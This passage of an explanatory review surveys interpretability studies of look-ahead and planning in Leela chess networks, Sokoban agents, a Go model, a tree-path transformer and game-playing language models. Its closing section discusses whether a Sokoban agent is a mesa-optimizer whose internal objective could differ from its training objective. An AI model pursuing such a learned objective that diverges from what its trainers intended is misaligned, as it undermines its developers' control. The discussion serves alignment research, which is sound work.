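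The researchers then tested whether this shift contributes to the failures. They calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for a concept, averaged it over 10,000 positions, and added a multiple of it to every square's activations at one layer. The best result came from reducing Leela's preference for limiting the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the solve rate on the general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half. Random directions performed much worse.

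At a fixed strength, this change allowed Leela to solve 519 additional puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice between safe and forcing moves, but weaker evidence that it removes a specific obstacle to a solution Leela has already calculated. The same change also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where the logit lens showed no earlier solution to restore. Puzzles usually reward bold moves, so any change that shifts Leela toward bold moves should raise its puzzle score.

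Sandmann and colleagues examined a version of this objection, that their concepts might simply mark captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that distinguished these moves more clearly tended to work better for steering, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best solve rate. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicted, so move type explains some of the effect but probably not all of it.

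Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence of a late override. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at that layer raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The steering seems to have worked mainly by stopping the final layer from lowering the correct move's probability, rather than by helping Leela find the move sooner.

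Lin and colleagues describe a possible example in the newer Leela network. In the position where the network ranks an immediate queen mate below a pawn capture, they removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, and the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Ablating one internal feature that detects the pawn raised the probability to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations involving this pawn.

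The pawn clearly affects the network's choice, but the explanation of why is less certain. Changing a feature related to queen exchanges, one of the proposed intermediate steps, raised the probability of the mate by less than four percentage points. Most of the effect must come through other routes, and the evidence is from only one position.

### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's training rewarded the final layer's preference for safe moves. They ran the tree search that Leela learned to imitate on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy from layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final policy was, by the error measure that training minimises.

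Training would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. A general preference for safety can still lower the average error on ordinary positions while raising it on a minority of tactical positions. The final layer helps overall even on these puzzles. Across the solved and forgotten puzzles, the average error is about 0.98 for the final policy and 1.21 for the policy from layer 13. On the solved puzzles alone, the layer 13 policy was closer to the target in only 7.3% of cases.

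When Leela plays as a full engine, the search corrects most of these mistakes. With a budget of eight positions, the engine finds the first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles. If it takes its policy from layer 13 instead, it does so in 75.3%. With 2,048 positions, the difference almost disappears (99.1% versus 99.3%).

### Whether the middle layers calculated the solution

The shift from aggressive to safe moves suggests another explanation for forgotten puzzles. If the earlier layers favor captures and checks in general, they will sometimes rank the correct move first by chance. This could happen often, since nearly all the solutions are forcing moves, and a puzzle counts as forgotten even if only one intermediate layer gets it right.

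The queen capture on f1 illustrates both possibilities. It already leads after layer 0, but the four queen captures, three of which lose badly, together have 98% of the probability there. This looks like a crude preference for capturing with the queen. At layer 12, the correct capture rises to 88.3% while the other three fall to 5.9%, which a general preference for captures can't explain. Cutting the L12H12 entry also lowers the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so information about the later mate supports the move.

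Sandmann and colleagues first counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. This was the case in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles. But look-ahead can add some support to a move that the network would have ranked first anyway.

To address this problem, they ran a second test on the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. They cut connections to see whether the move would lose first place.

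| Connection removed | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The L12H12 entry from the 3rd move's square to the 1st | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in that head | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The strongest other entry in that head | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When they also cut the corresponding entry in L13H3, the correct move lost first place in 44.4% of the puzzles. Its median probability at layer 13 was only 39%, so a small disturbance could sometimes displace it, as the controls show.

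Given these results, luck is unlikely to explain the whole set. In a substantial minority of the tested puzzles, the correct move ranks first at layer 13 only because Leela uses information about a later move. The true share may be higher, because that information can also pass through other parts of the network.

The question is still open for the remaining puzzles. The test doesn't cover those where the correct move had already lost first place by layer 13. If a move led only before layer 12, L12H12 can't have put it in first place, and the early layers' preference for forcing moves becomes a more likely explanation. Sandmann and colleagues state that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". That claim is too general for this evidence, and it is slightly misleading where look-ahead is present, because the look-ahead information still raises the correct move's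 probability in the final output, but not by enough to make it the top move.

Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's choice of move, and the others can outweigh it. This weakens any argument that Leela didn't look ahead because it failed on a combination. It also means that finding the look-ahead mechanism at work in a position isn't enough to predict Leela's move.

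## Results from other games and architectures

Most of the evidence so far comes from one chess network and two Sokoban agents that share the DRC architecture. The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, and plans might be much rarer in networks without that kind of memory. Several studies have looked at other networks and games, though usually in less depth.

### Sokoban agents of other sizes

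Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per action, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once. Both perform nine layers of computation in sequence, like the DRC(3,3), but the DRC(1,9) reuses one set of weights while the DRC(9,1) has nine. They trained each network for 100 million steps.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
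| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Layers where probes read box pushes well | Its only layer | 6 to 8 |
| Layers where probes read the agent's steps well | Its only layer | 8 and 9 |

In both agents, one-square probes could decode the map of arrows, the map became more accurate during thinking steps, and editing it redirected the agent. The 0.8% gain is too small to matter much. It is also surprising, because five thinking steps give the DRC(1,9) 45 extra ticks and the DRC(9,1) only five. The number of ticks alone therefore doesn't determine how much an agent benefits from more thinking time.

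In the DRC(9,1), edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent represents its box plans in layers 6 to 8 but changes them only at layer 6. The DRC(3,3) showed a similar mismatch between probe accuracy and how well edits worked.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the smallest case, a DRC(1,1) with one layer and one tick. Their box-direction probe had an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for the DRC(3,3) on hard ones, and it was worst at predicting distant pushes. The plan still improved during thinking steps. Extra thinking steps also removed about 60% of the agent's early pacing cycles, compared with 75% for the larger agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their main findings also hold for this network, but that it plans over a shorter range.

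### Two networks without memory

Both groups also studied a ResNet, which, like Leela, keeps no memory between actions. Their conclusions appear to differ, since Bush and colleagues report something like iterative planning, while Taufeeque and colleagues state that only one of their main findings, the presence of a plan, holds for the ResNet.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
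| Residual blocks | 24 | 9 |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2.003 billion |
| Where the box plan improves | Up to about layer 10 | Layers 1 to 4 |
| Edits to the plan | Most successful at layer 1 | None reported |

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as improvement. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for plans that improve over successive steps. A network without memory can't improve its plans this way, and it can't gain time by pacing either. But like Bush and colleagues, they found that the plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass. In both networks, this improvement took place in roughly the first two-fifths of the layers.

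Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on all the layers of their ResNet reached an F1 of 84.5%, while probes on single layers reached at most 63.9%. They suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. They describe the plan as causal, but their evidence for this network comes only from probes. The causal evidence comes from Bush and colleagues' ResNet, where edits at the first layer were very successful even though probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues think the network forms an initial plan at the first layer and then refines it. An early edit also leaves 23 blocks in which the network can adjust the rest of its plan, and that alone may explain the result.

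### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. They first looked for the concept they had found in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will step onto a square at any later point in the episode, and saw little sign of it. After some experimentation, they found that one-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Probes predicted the direction of movement much better from a 3×3 block than from a single square, so the network may spread that information over neighbouring squares or may not store it directly.

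The shorter horizon makes sense, because the ghosts' movements depend on the agent's, so a route planned far ahead would often become useless. But the researchers chose the 16-step concept after another had failed, and they did not test whether editing it changes the agent's behaviour. For now, this is evidence that a DRC can represent its near future in a second game, but not that it uses that representation to choose its actions.

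### Ladders in Go

In Go, a ladder is a forced sequence in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the other extends the group to escape. The pattern runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender loses the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the defender escapes. A distant stone can therefore determine whether a move is good, which makes ladders a natural test of look-ahead.

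Haoxing Du investigated ladders in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), more than a year before the work on Leela. The model was Leela Zero, a ResNet with 40 blocks and 47 million parameters. Like Leela, it has a policy head trained to predict the results of a tree search, and Du studied the network without the search. Some Go programs use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero receives no information about them beyond the stones on the board.

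Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the other board. Patching channel 118, one of 256, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability. The channel with the next largest effect produced 15.7%.

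The network also evaluates the ladder almost as soon as its architecture allows. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the place where the ladder continues, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4.

This is strong evidence that channel 118 encodes whether the ladder works, but it doesn't show that the network simulates the ladder move by move. Because the two boards differ only in the breaker, the patch can show only where the network carries information about the breaker. The network might represent the sequence of forced moves, or it might have learned to detect stones on the relevant diagonal. Human players also often read a simple ladder by looking along its path.

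Explaining how the channel forms would help settle this, but Du explained it only in part. A set of 154 layer-channel combinations accounted for about 40% of the channel's effect, and the analysis covered only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. The network has separate mechanisms for the other three directions, which suggests that it did not learn one general rule for ladders. The later chess and Sokoban studies use similar methods but don't address this question.

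An expert Go player commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* pointed to positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The player took this as a sign that such networks learn heuristics built on other heuristics rather than a correct general algorithm.

### A transformer that finds paths in trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network trained on a simple puzzle, in which the mechanism is much clearer. The network receives a list of the connections in a 16-node tree, where each node has at most two children, along with the starting node at the top (the root) and a goal at the end of one of the branches. It must output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. The network has six layers, one attention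 head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

To choose the next node at a fork, the network has to identify which branch leads to the goal. It does this by working backward from the goal. For example, if the tree contains the connections A→B, B→C and C→G, and the network is at A with G as the goal, it traces the path from G to C to B.

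1. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection, so that the entry for G also records that its parent is C. It also copies the goal G to the position where the network will produce its answer.
2. The second layer looks up G, finds its parent C, and adds C to the answer position.
3. The third layer looks up C and adds B.
4. The fourth layer looks up B and adds A. The chain has now reached the current node, so the next move must be to B.

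The first layer only prepares the list, so a network with L layers can climb at most L−1 levels this way, or five in this case. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the account is right, this replacement should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance.

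For longer paths, the network also builds chains from other nodes and stores them at input positions that are no longer in use. It can then join the chain that starts at the goal to one that starts further up. Disrupting the stored chains had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. If the path is too long even for this, the last two layers use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. The heuristic can be wrong, but it works well when the goal is still far away.

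This network clearly computes later steps to choose the current one. It is less clear whether it searches, because every node has only one parent, so working backward never requires a choice. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same kind of task, makes this asymmetry between working backward and forward explicit. It considers whether a one-layer transformer can learn the task by writing out the backward path and then reversing it, using a longer answer in place of extra layers. Chess has no such shortcut, because many different positions could lead to the same checkmate.

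The account also covers only one small network and lists that start at the bottom of the tree. The network was trained on shuffled lists, and Brinkmann and colleagues report that it seems to use similar mechanisms for other orders. Despite these limits, the account shows that a transformer can combine an exact procedure, parallel partial plans and a fallback heuristic in a single pass, so evidence for one of these in Leela would not rule out the others.

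### Language models that play board games

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it moves, which seems to make it easier to see whether it looks ahead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) compared the written reasoning of small language models with their activations. The models had learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning, with rewards for legal moves, correct formatting and the best move. The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose the best move in 8% of positions before this training and in about 76% afterward.

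The model's written reasoning sometimes contains a plan of the form "if I play here, the opponent must play there", followed by an optimal move. But the same text may get the board wrong. In one case, it describes a board with six empty squares as having only one. Nagar and Tan take this as evidence that the plan is not based on the actual position.

However, their clearest example is weaker than it looks. The model's written plan is to win by forcing its opponent to block on the centre square, which the opponent already occupies. The opponent is also threatening to win on both remaining squares, so the model loses whatever it does, and either move counts as optimal. The example shows that the written plan is wrong, but not that the model plays well despite a bad plan.

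The internal evidence is more systematic. Nagar and Tan trained probes on activations from before and after reinforcement learning. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe reads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced win or a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Training made the model far better at the game but did not make the strategic situation any easier to decode from its activations. It did change the most prominent information in the middle layers from whose turn it was to the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt.

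They also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. With patching at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows where in the model information about the board determines the move, but not how the model worked out the move.

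These results don't rule out look-ahead. The probes tested for the type of situation, not for specific future moves as the probes used on Leela did. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss a plan that it built while writing.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of larger models playing four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning texts from 14 models into trees of the moves each model considered. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, whereas earlier work estimated four to six for humans. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

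The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. For every model, the best predictions came from scoring the position right after each first move and ignoring everything deeper. In 1,236 cases only this method predicted the choice correctly, and in 512 cases only a method that used the whole tree did. Removing selected paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the choice depended mainly on the shallow part.

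Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper lines but don't act on them. A model could still look ahead internally when it judges the position after a first move, as Leela might, but a study of the text alone would not detect this. The models they analysed, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind the best current ones.

### Recurrence, spatial layout and training signal

A network doesn't need recurrence to represent future actions, since the ResNets and the tree transformer do so in a single pass. Recurrence seems to help mainly by letting a network continue a plan instead of starting again at every action. This may be why the DRC(3,3) solves many more medium Sokoban levels than Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, even though the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. Recurrence also avoids a fixed limit on the number of steps, like the tree transformer's, but the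 DRC's failures on large boards show that it has other limits.

A spatial layout may help researchers find plans more than it helps networks form them. In Leela, Leela Zero and the Sokoban agents, researchers know where to look for information about a square. The tree transformer has no such layout, but it still stores partial paths in whatever positions are available. Researchers found these paths by following the model's attention from one position to another, which is much harder in a language model with billions of parameters. This difficulty may partly explain why the evidence for internal plans in language models is weaker.

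The effect of the training signal is the hardest to judge. Leela and Leela Zero learned from the results of a search, the tree transformer from correct paths, and the Sokoban agents from rewards alone. Representations of future moves or actions appear in Leela, the tree transformer and the Sokoban agents, so they don't seem to require one particular signal. But the games and architectures also differ, and none of these studies trained the same network on the same game with two different signals.

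## Whether the evidence shows search or learned heuristics

Researchers agree more about what they have found inside these networks than about whether to call it search or learned heuristics. A network could generate several plans without evaluating them or choosing the best, so it helps to consider these parts of search separately.

### The parts of a search

An appendix to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how well-known programs search. At each step, A* explores the state with the smallest sum of the distance travelled and the estimated distance remaining. Once it has complete paths, it chooses between them by their actual length. Stockfish uses rules to decide which moves to try first and which to skip, and it uses a learned evaluation function to score the positions where it stops searching. AlphaZero's learned policy guides its exploration, and its learned value estimates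 affect its final choice.

Even the standard examples of search therefore rely on heuristics to decide where to look, and the chess programs also use them to evaluate the positions they reach. Evidence that a network uses heuristics doesn't rule out search. The table lists what the studies found for each part.

| Part of a search | Leela | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| States | Information about future moves on their target squares; no whole future board found | A route for each box; no whole future board found |
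| Transition model | Partial: attention heads that follow the movement of the pieces | Partial: kernels that encode where a push takes a box |
| Several candidates | Two lines affect the output at once in selected puzzles | Two routes for one box can be active at once |
| Evaluation | The consequences of the 3rd move affect the choice; how Leela scores them is unknown | Blocked routes weaken; no separate value for each plan found |
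| Selection | The policy head converts scores for moves into probabilities | Directions compete until one remains |

The first row is the weakest for both networks. Jenner and colleagues first thought of probing Leela for future board positions. But a linear probe can succeed with one way of describing a position and fail with another that seems equivalent, and it was unclear what the probe should find when several futures were plausible. So they looked for future moves instead.

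The difference matters because a move changes more than the square it lands on. In the knight puzzle, the rook can give mate only after Black's pawn has left the h-file. A program that represents whole positions accounts for this by updating the board. Leela must also account for it, but could do so with a learned rule about knights on g6 and pawns on h7, without representing the board after the capture.

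### Two candidate lines in chess

The main test of whether Leela considers more than one line comes from Cruz, who looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela also had to give at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up, so that each first move led to a predictable line.

Other conditions made the results easier to interpret. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, which had to be three moves long. It also could not end in mate, because Leela seems to treat mates differently. The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. The altered boards used for patching had to damage both lines. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

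The two lines are labeled A and B here. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's third move often did the same, and the results also held when A and B were swapped. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and seemed strongest for the patterns of squares in which L12H12 is important. The published plots cover four patterns with 36 to 111 puzzles each, so the evidence for any one pattern is fairly limited.

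Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines. The result supports this, but part of it follows from the policy head's probabilities adding up to 1. Suppose moves A and B each start at 45%, with 10% for all other moves. If patching lowers the policy head's score for B by 1 and leaves its other scores alone, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%, even if nothing in the network compares the lines before the scores are converted to probabilities.

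The new information is therefore that the 3rd move in each line, A or B, supports that line's own 1st move. L12H12 seems to handle the two lines separately, as there was little attention from one line's squares to the other's. An ordinary search program can also score each line separately and then take the highest score, so this separation isn't evidence against search. It is harder to tell whether Leela's scores come from working out where the lines lead.

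The choice of puzzles gives some reason for doubt. Cruz describes the two moves as about equally good, but a Lichess puzzle normally has only one move that preserves the player's advantage. If one of them is the solution, an accurate evaluation of both outcomes should show that the other is clearly worse. Leela's evaluation may be too shallow in these positions, or something else may outweigh it, as in the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues. But the puzzles were chosen because Leela was undecided, so they are weak evidence of how well it usually evaluates competing lines.

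Cruz also looked for positions in which either of two first moves, both sacrifices of the usual kind, forced mate on the player's second turn. The Lichess collection had none, so Cruz composed some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. In one such failure, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, Leela favoured the mates and the attention became much stronger.

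In these positions, L12H12 also connected the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. Cruz suggests that this mixing reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could equally mean that the head connects any likely mating square with any promising first move, whether or not they belong to the same line. A few handmade positions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

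Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines. In their announcement, Jenner and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence for this that was difficult to turn into systematic experiments. They also describe how Leela could look ahead without searching. It might examine one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that looked safe without checking where it led.

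### Competing routes in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a value attached to each plan but could not see one in their results, although probes on individual squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation in the agent's estimate of future reward.

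They also compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level with the number of states A* had to explore. They report no correlation in the text but a weak one in the plot's caption. Either way, what is hard for the agent differs from what is hard for A*.

The comparison is weak evidence about search in general. A* looks for an optimal solution, while the agent only needs one that works. The number of states A* explores also changes with its estimate of the remaining distance, here the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. And if a network extends many routes at once, the time it needs should depend more on the routes' length than on their number. Levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that their agent might search with a different heuristic and that the rest of their evidence fits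 either view.

Their third reason for doubt was that they never saw the network represent two plans at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later removed this reason by showing that two routes for the same box can be active at once.

Bush and colleagues say their agent performs "parallelized bidirectional search". The weight analysis of the FAR.AI agent directly supports the first two words, since its kernels extend routes from boxes and targets in many places at once. Whether "search" is also right depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. Bush and colleagues accept avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. By that standard, a network that abandons a route when it reaches a wall has evaluated the route. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a predicted value for each plan that determines which one the agent follows, which is a more specific criterion.

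In the experiment where the researchers made the agent take a route of 13 squares instead of 7, the choice depended on which route connected first and how strongly. They started the network with both routes partly drawn in its memory. When each route was two squares short of completion, the longer one won because its activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. A procedure that compared the routes by expected reward would have chosen the shorter one both times.

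The agent also fails in ways that a search over whole boards would not. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which it never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target. They relate this to Sussman's anomaly, in which a planner works on one goal at a time and the goals interfere. In an example from Bush and colleagues, the Cambridge agent detected such a conflict and sent one box elsewhere. So a DRC can resolve conflicts between boxes, but not reliably.

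The two groups' conclusions are therefore more similar than they sound. The agent generates alternatives, removes routes that fail and settles on one, but nobody has shown that it calculates a value for each alternative.

### Patterns that span several moves

For chess, p.b. has argued that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves and learns their exceptions one at a time. This objection to the patching results also applies to the two-line experiment, because a network could recognise two patterns at once and score each one.

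According to p.b., the views differ on how the network handles combinations it has never seen. Suppose no training position had shown a piece blocking the rook's mate on h4. A pattern-recognising network might well have a general mechanism for calculating that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, but it would still play the knight move because it would never have learned that this matters here. A network that looked ahead would examine the rook move, find the bishop's reply and detect that the mate fails.

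In the discussion of his team's announcement, Jenner replied that generalisation comes in degrees. A network that has seen a bishop block a mate on h4 might or might not recognise the same defence on h3. It might also recognise the defence anywhere on the h-file, against any rook mate, when the attacking piece is a bishop, or when the target is a trapped queen instead of a king. Jenner saw no point on this scale where pattern recognition ends and look-ahead begins. But p.b. considered everything on the scale to be pattern recognition, and used "calculation" to mean going through the moves and seeing what is there, which can give near certainty even in a position unlike any seen before.

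p.b. also made an argument about memory. A pattern recogniser gets better by storing more patterns, but a search algorithm needs less stored knowledge. If training pushed a network from one towards the other, there should be a turning point at which it discards much of what it has stored and relies on the algorithm. Small networks trained on toy tasks do sometimes make a change like this, which researchers call grokking. p.b. doubts that it happens in Leela.

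Jenner agreed with much of this, and expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he pictured a different scale, running from a look-up table of positions to brute-force search without heuristics. The need for storage starts to fall as soon as one moves away from the table, so there is no obvious turning point, and Leela is far from both ends. Jenner therefore avoids saying which side Leela is on. He claims only that its computation has a particular structure, in which representations of future moves affect the current move.

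The memory argument seems weaker than the one about new combinations, because stored knowledge is still useful to a system that searches. The full Leela engine runs an explicit tree search and still depends on a network with around 100 million parameters to guide it. A network that searched internally might keep just as much knowledge to guide its search. If Leela had discarded many stored patterns during training, that would be good evidence for an algorithm, but the absence of such a loss is only weak evidence against one.

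The argument about new combinations is harder to answer with the existing data. Leela gives low estimates of its winning chances on composed problems, which supports p.b.'s view, at least for strange positions. But Leela also reuses L12H12 across many positions and at different points in a line, as Jenner's view would suggest. Both could be right about different parts of the network. Leela might have a general way of connecting a future move to the present one, along with many learned conditions that determine when it works well.

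### What limited depth rules out

Leela's 15 layers may seem too few for a search. They are certainly too few to copy the search that produced its training data, because that search makes hundreds of visits that depend on the results of earlier ones.

A much smaller search could fit in Leela's 15 layers. The transformer trained to find paths in trees moves back one node per layer, and at that rate 15 layers would be enough for the seven-move lines that Cruz studied. But a step in chess probably needs more computation than a step in a tree, and Leela also has to recognise the pieces and threats first. In the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, information about the 3rd move matters most around layers 10 and 11 and reaches the 1st move's square around layer 12. That leaves few layers for examining one line, rejecting it and starting on another.

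Depth limits how many steps a network can compute in sequence, but not how many lines it can follow at the same time. One commenter on the announcement by Jenner and colleagues expected that a network able to follow one line could follow several in parallel, somewhat like beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step. The two-line experiment fits this suggestion.

The DeepMind chess transformer gained little from having more than eight layers, and the same commenter took this as a sign that networks of this kind have trouble learning deeper look-ahead. That is a reasonable guess, but the deeper networks in that comparison had less capacity in each layer, which may have offset any gain from longer look-ahead.

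The argument from depth is weak for the DRC because its memory carries results from one action to the next. Over a 30-step solution, it performs 270 sequential layers of computation, and six thinking steps add another 54. But much of this computation happens after the first push, when a serious mistake may already be irreversible. Extra layers also do not stop activation from fading along a long route.

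### Larger boards

Researchers often cite good performance on problems unlike those in training as evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, as Taufeeque and colleagues note. In their own results, performance on human-designed levels clearly declines as the levels get larger.

| Size of the level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
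| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Size alone may not explain the decline, because the collections also vary in difficulty and number of boxes. The researchers also found the levels hard in the collections where the agent solved none. The largest levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels.

Generalisation to larger boards rules out a network that has memorised layouts, but it doesn't distinguish search from local heuristics. A DRC applies the same weights at every square, so any rule it has learned for extending a route also applies on a larger board. A fixed rule such as "continue in a straight line until something is in the way" would generalise to larger boards without comparing routes.

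The agent's failures don't settle the question either. It failed on large zig-zags, which suggested a heuristic with a fixed range, but the same procedure could handle longer routes once the researchers strengthened some of the agent's weights. Without that change, the procedure would have failed whether we call it a search or a heuristic.

Varying distance is probably the wrong way to test whether the agent evaluates alternatives, because a zig-zag level requires it to find one long route and offers few real choices. Levels of ordinary size in which the boxes interfere with one another in new ways would be a better test.

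### Training on the answers of a search

Leela learned from the results of a tree search, but that doesn't establish whether the network itself learned to search. Some people conclude that it must have, because search produced the results it learned from. Others conclude that it has only an amortized heuristic, because it learned to give those results without running the search.

For a position s, the usual training error for the policy is

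−Σ_a π(a|s) · log p(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a and p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to that move. The error depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't favour either method directly.

Training does favor networks that use information about future moves. In the knight puzzle, the tree search gives most of its visits to the knight move because of the rook mate that follows. If a defender covers h4, most visits go to other moves. A network must therefore take the defender into account to predict the visits well. It could store the defender as one more exception to a pattern about knights, or it could represent the rook move, check whether it works and pass the result back to the knight's square. The second method is more general because the same computation would help with many other combinations.

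A network that replaces hundreds of search evaluations with a single forward pass may still look ahead within that pass, representing a future move and using it to choose the current one. Leela seems to do this in some positions and may rely on patterns alone in others.

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards alone, which makes it harder to explain their internal routes as an imitation of another planner. Training this way doesn't show that the agents build those routes by searching.

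### Whether the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

The 2025 version of the FAR.AI weight analysis makes a stronger claim, that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, and the revised version keeps this claim in its discussion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defines it strictly.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training algorithm's objective. For example, an agent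 trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things, and the difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that behaviour can't settle whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. An observer could still describe the cap as if it had a goal, which the paper calls a behavioral objective. Any system has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, but a mesa-objective has to be what the system actually uses to choose among alternatives.

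*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* bases its case on the planning process and on the path activations, which it treats as a learned value function that differs from the training reward.

The planning process partly meets the definition, since the network represents alternative routes and stronger ones displace weaker ones. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective, meaning a function that takes a candidate and returns a score. In the DRC, the same activations represent a route and determine how well it competes, and the outcome also depends partly on factors outside those activations. The study describes the preference for shorter routes as implicit in how the mechanism works. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, such an implicit preference looks more like a behavioral objective than a mesa-objective.

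The mismatch with the reward doesn't help decide the question either. An optimizer with a slightly wrong objective would sometimes take the longer route, but so would a system that represents no objective and follows whichever route is strongest.

A better argument for the claim is that the network marks the targets in its own channels and builds routes backward from them. If the rest of the network uses those channels to determine where boxes should end up, one could call them an explicit representation of the goal, though the definition doesn't specify exactly what form such a representation must take. A direct test would be to write a false target onto an empty square in these channels, leave the picture of the board unchanged, and see whether the network builds a route to that square and pushes a box there. The encoder also starts routes directly from the picture, so the test might have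 to edit the encoder's contribution too. If the agent pushed a box to the false target, the case for an explicit goal would be much stronger, though the goal would be "a box on this square" rather than the full reward.

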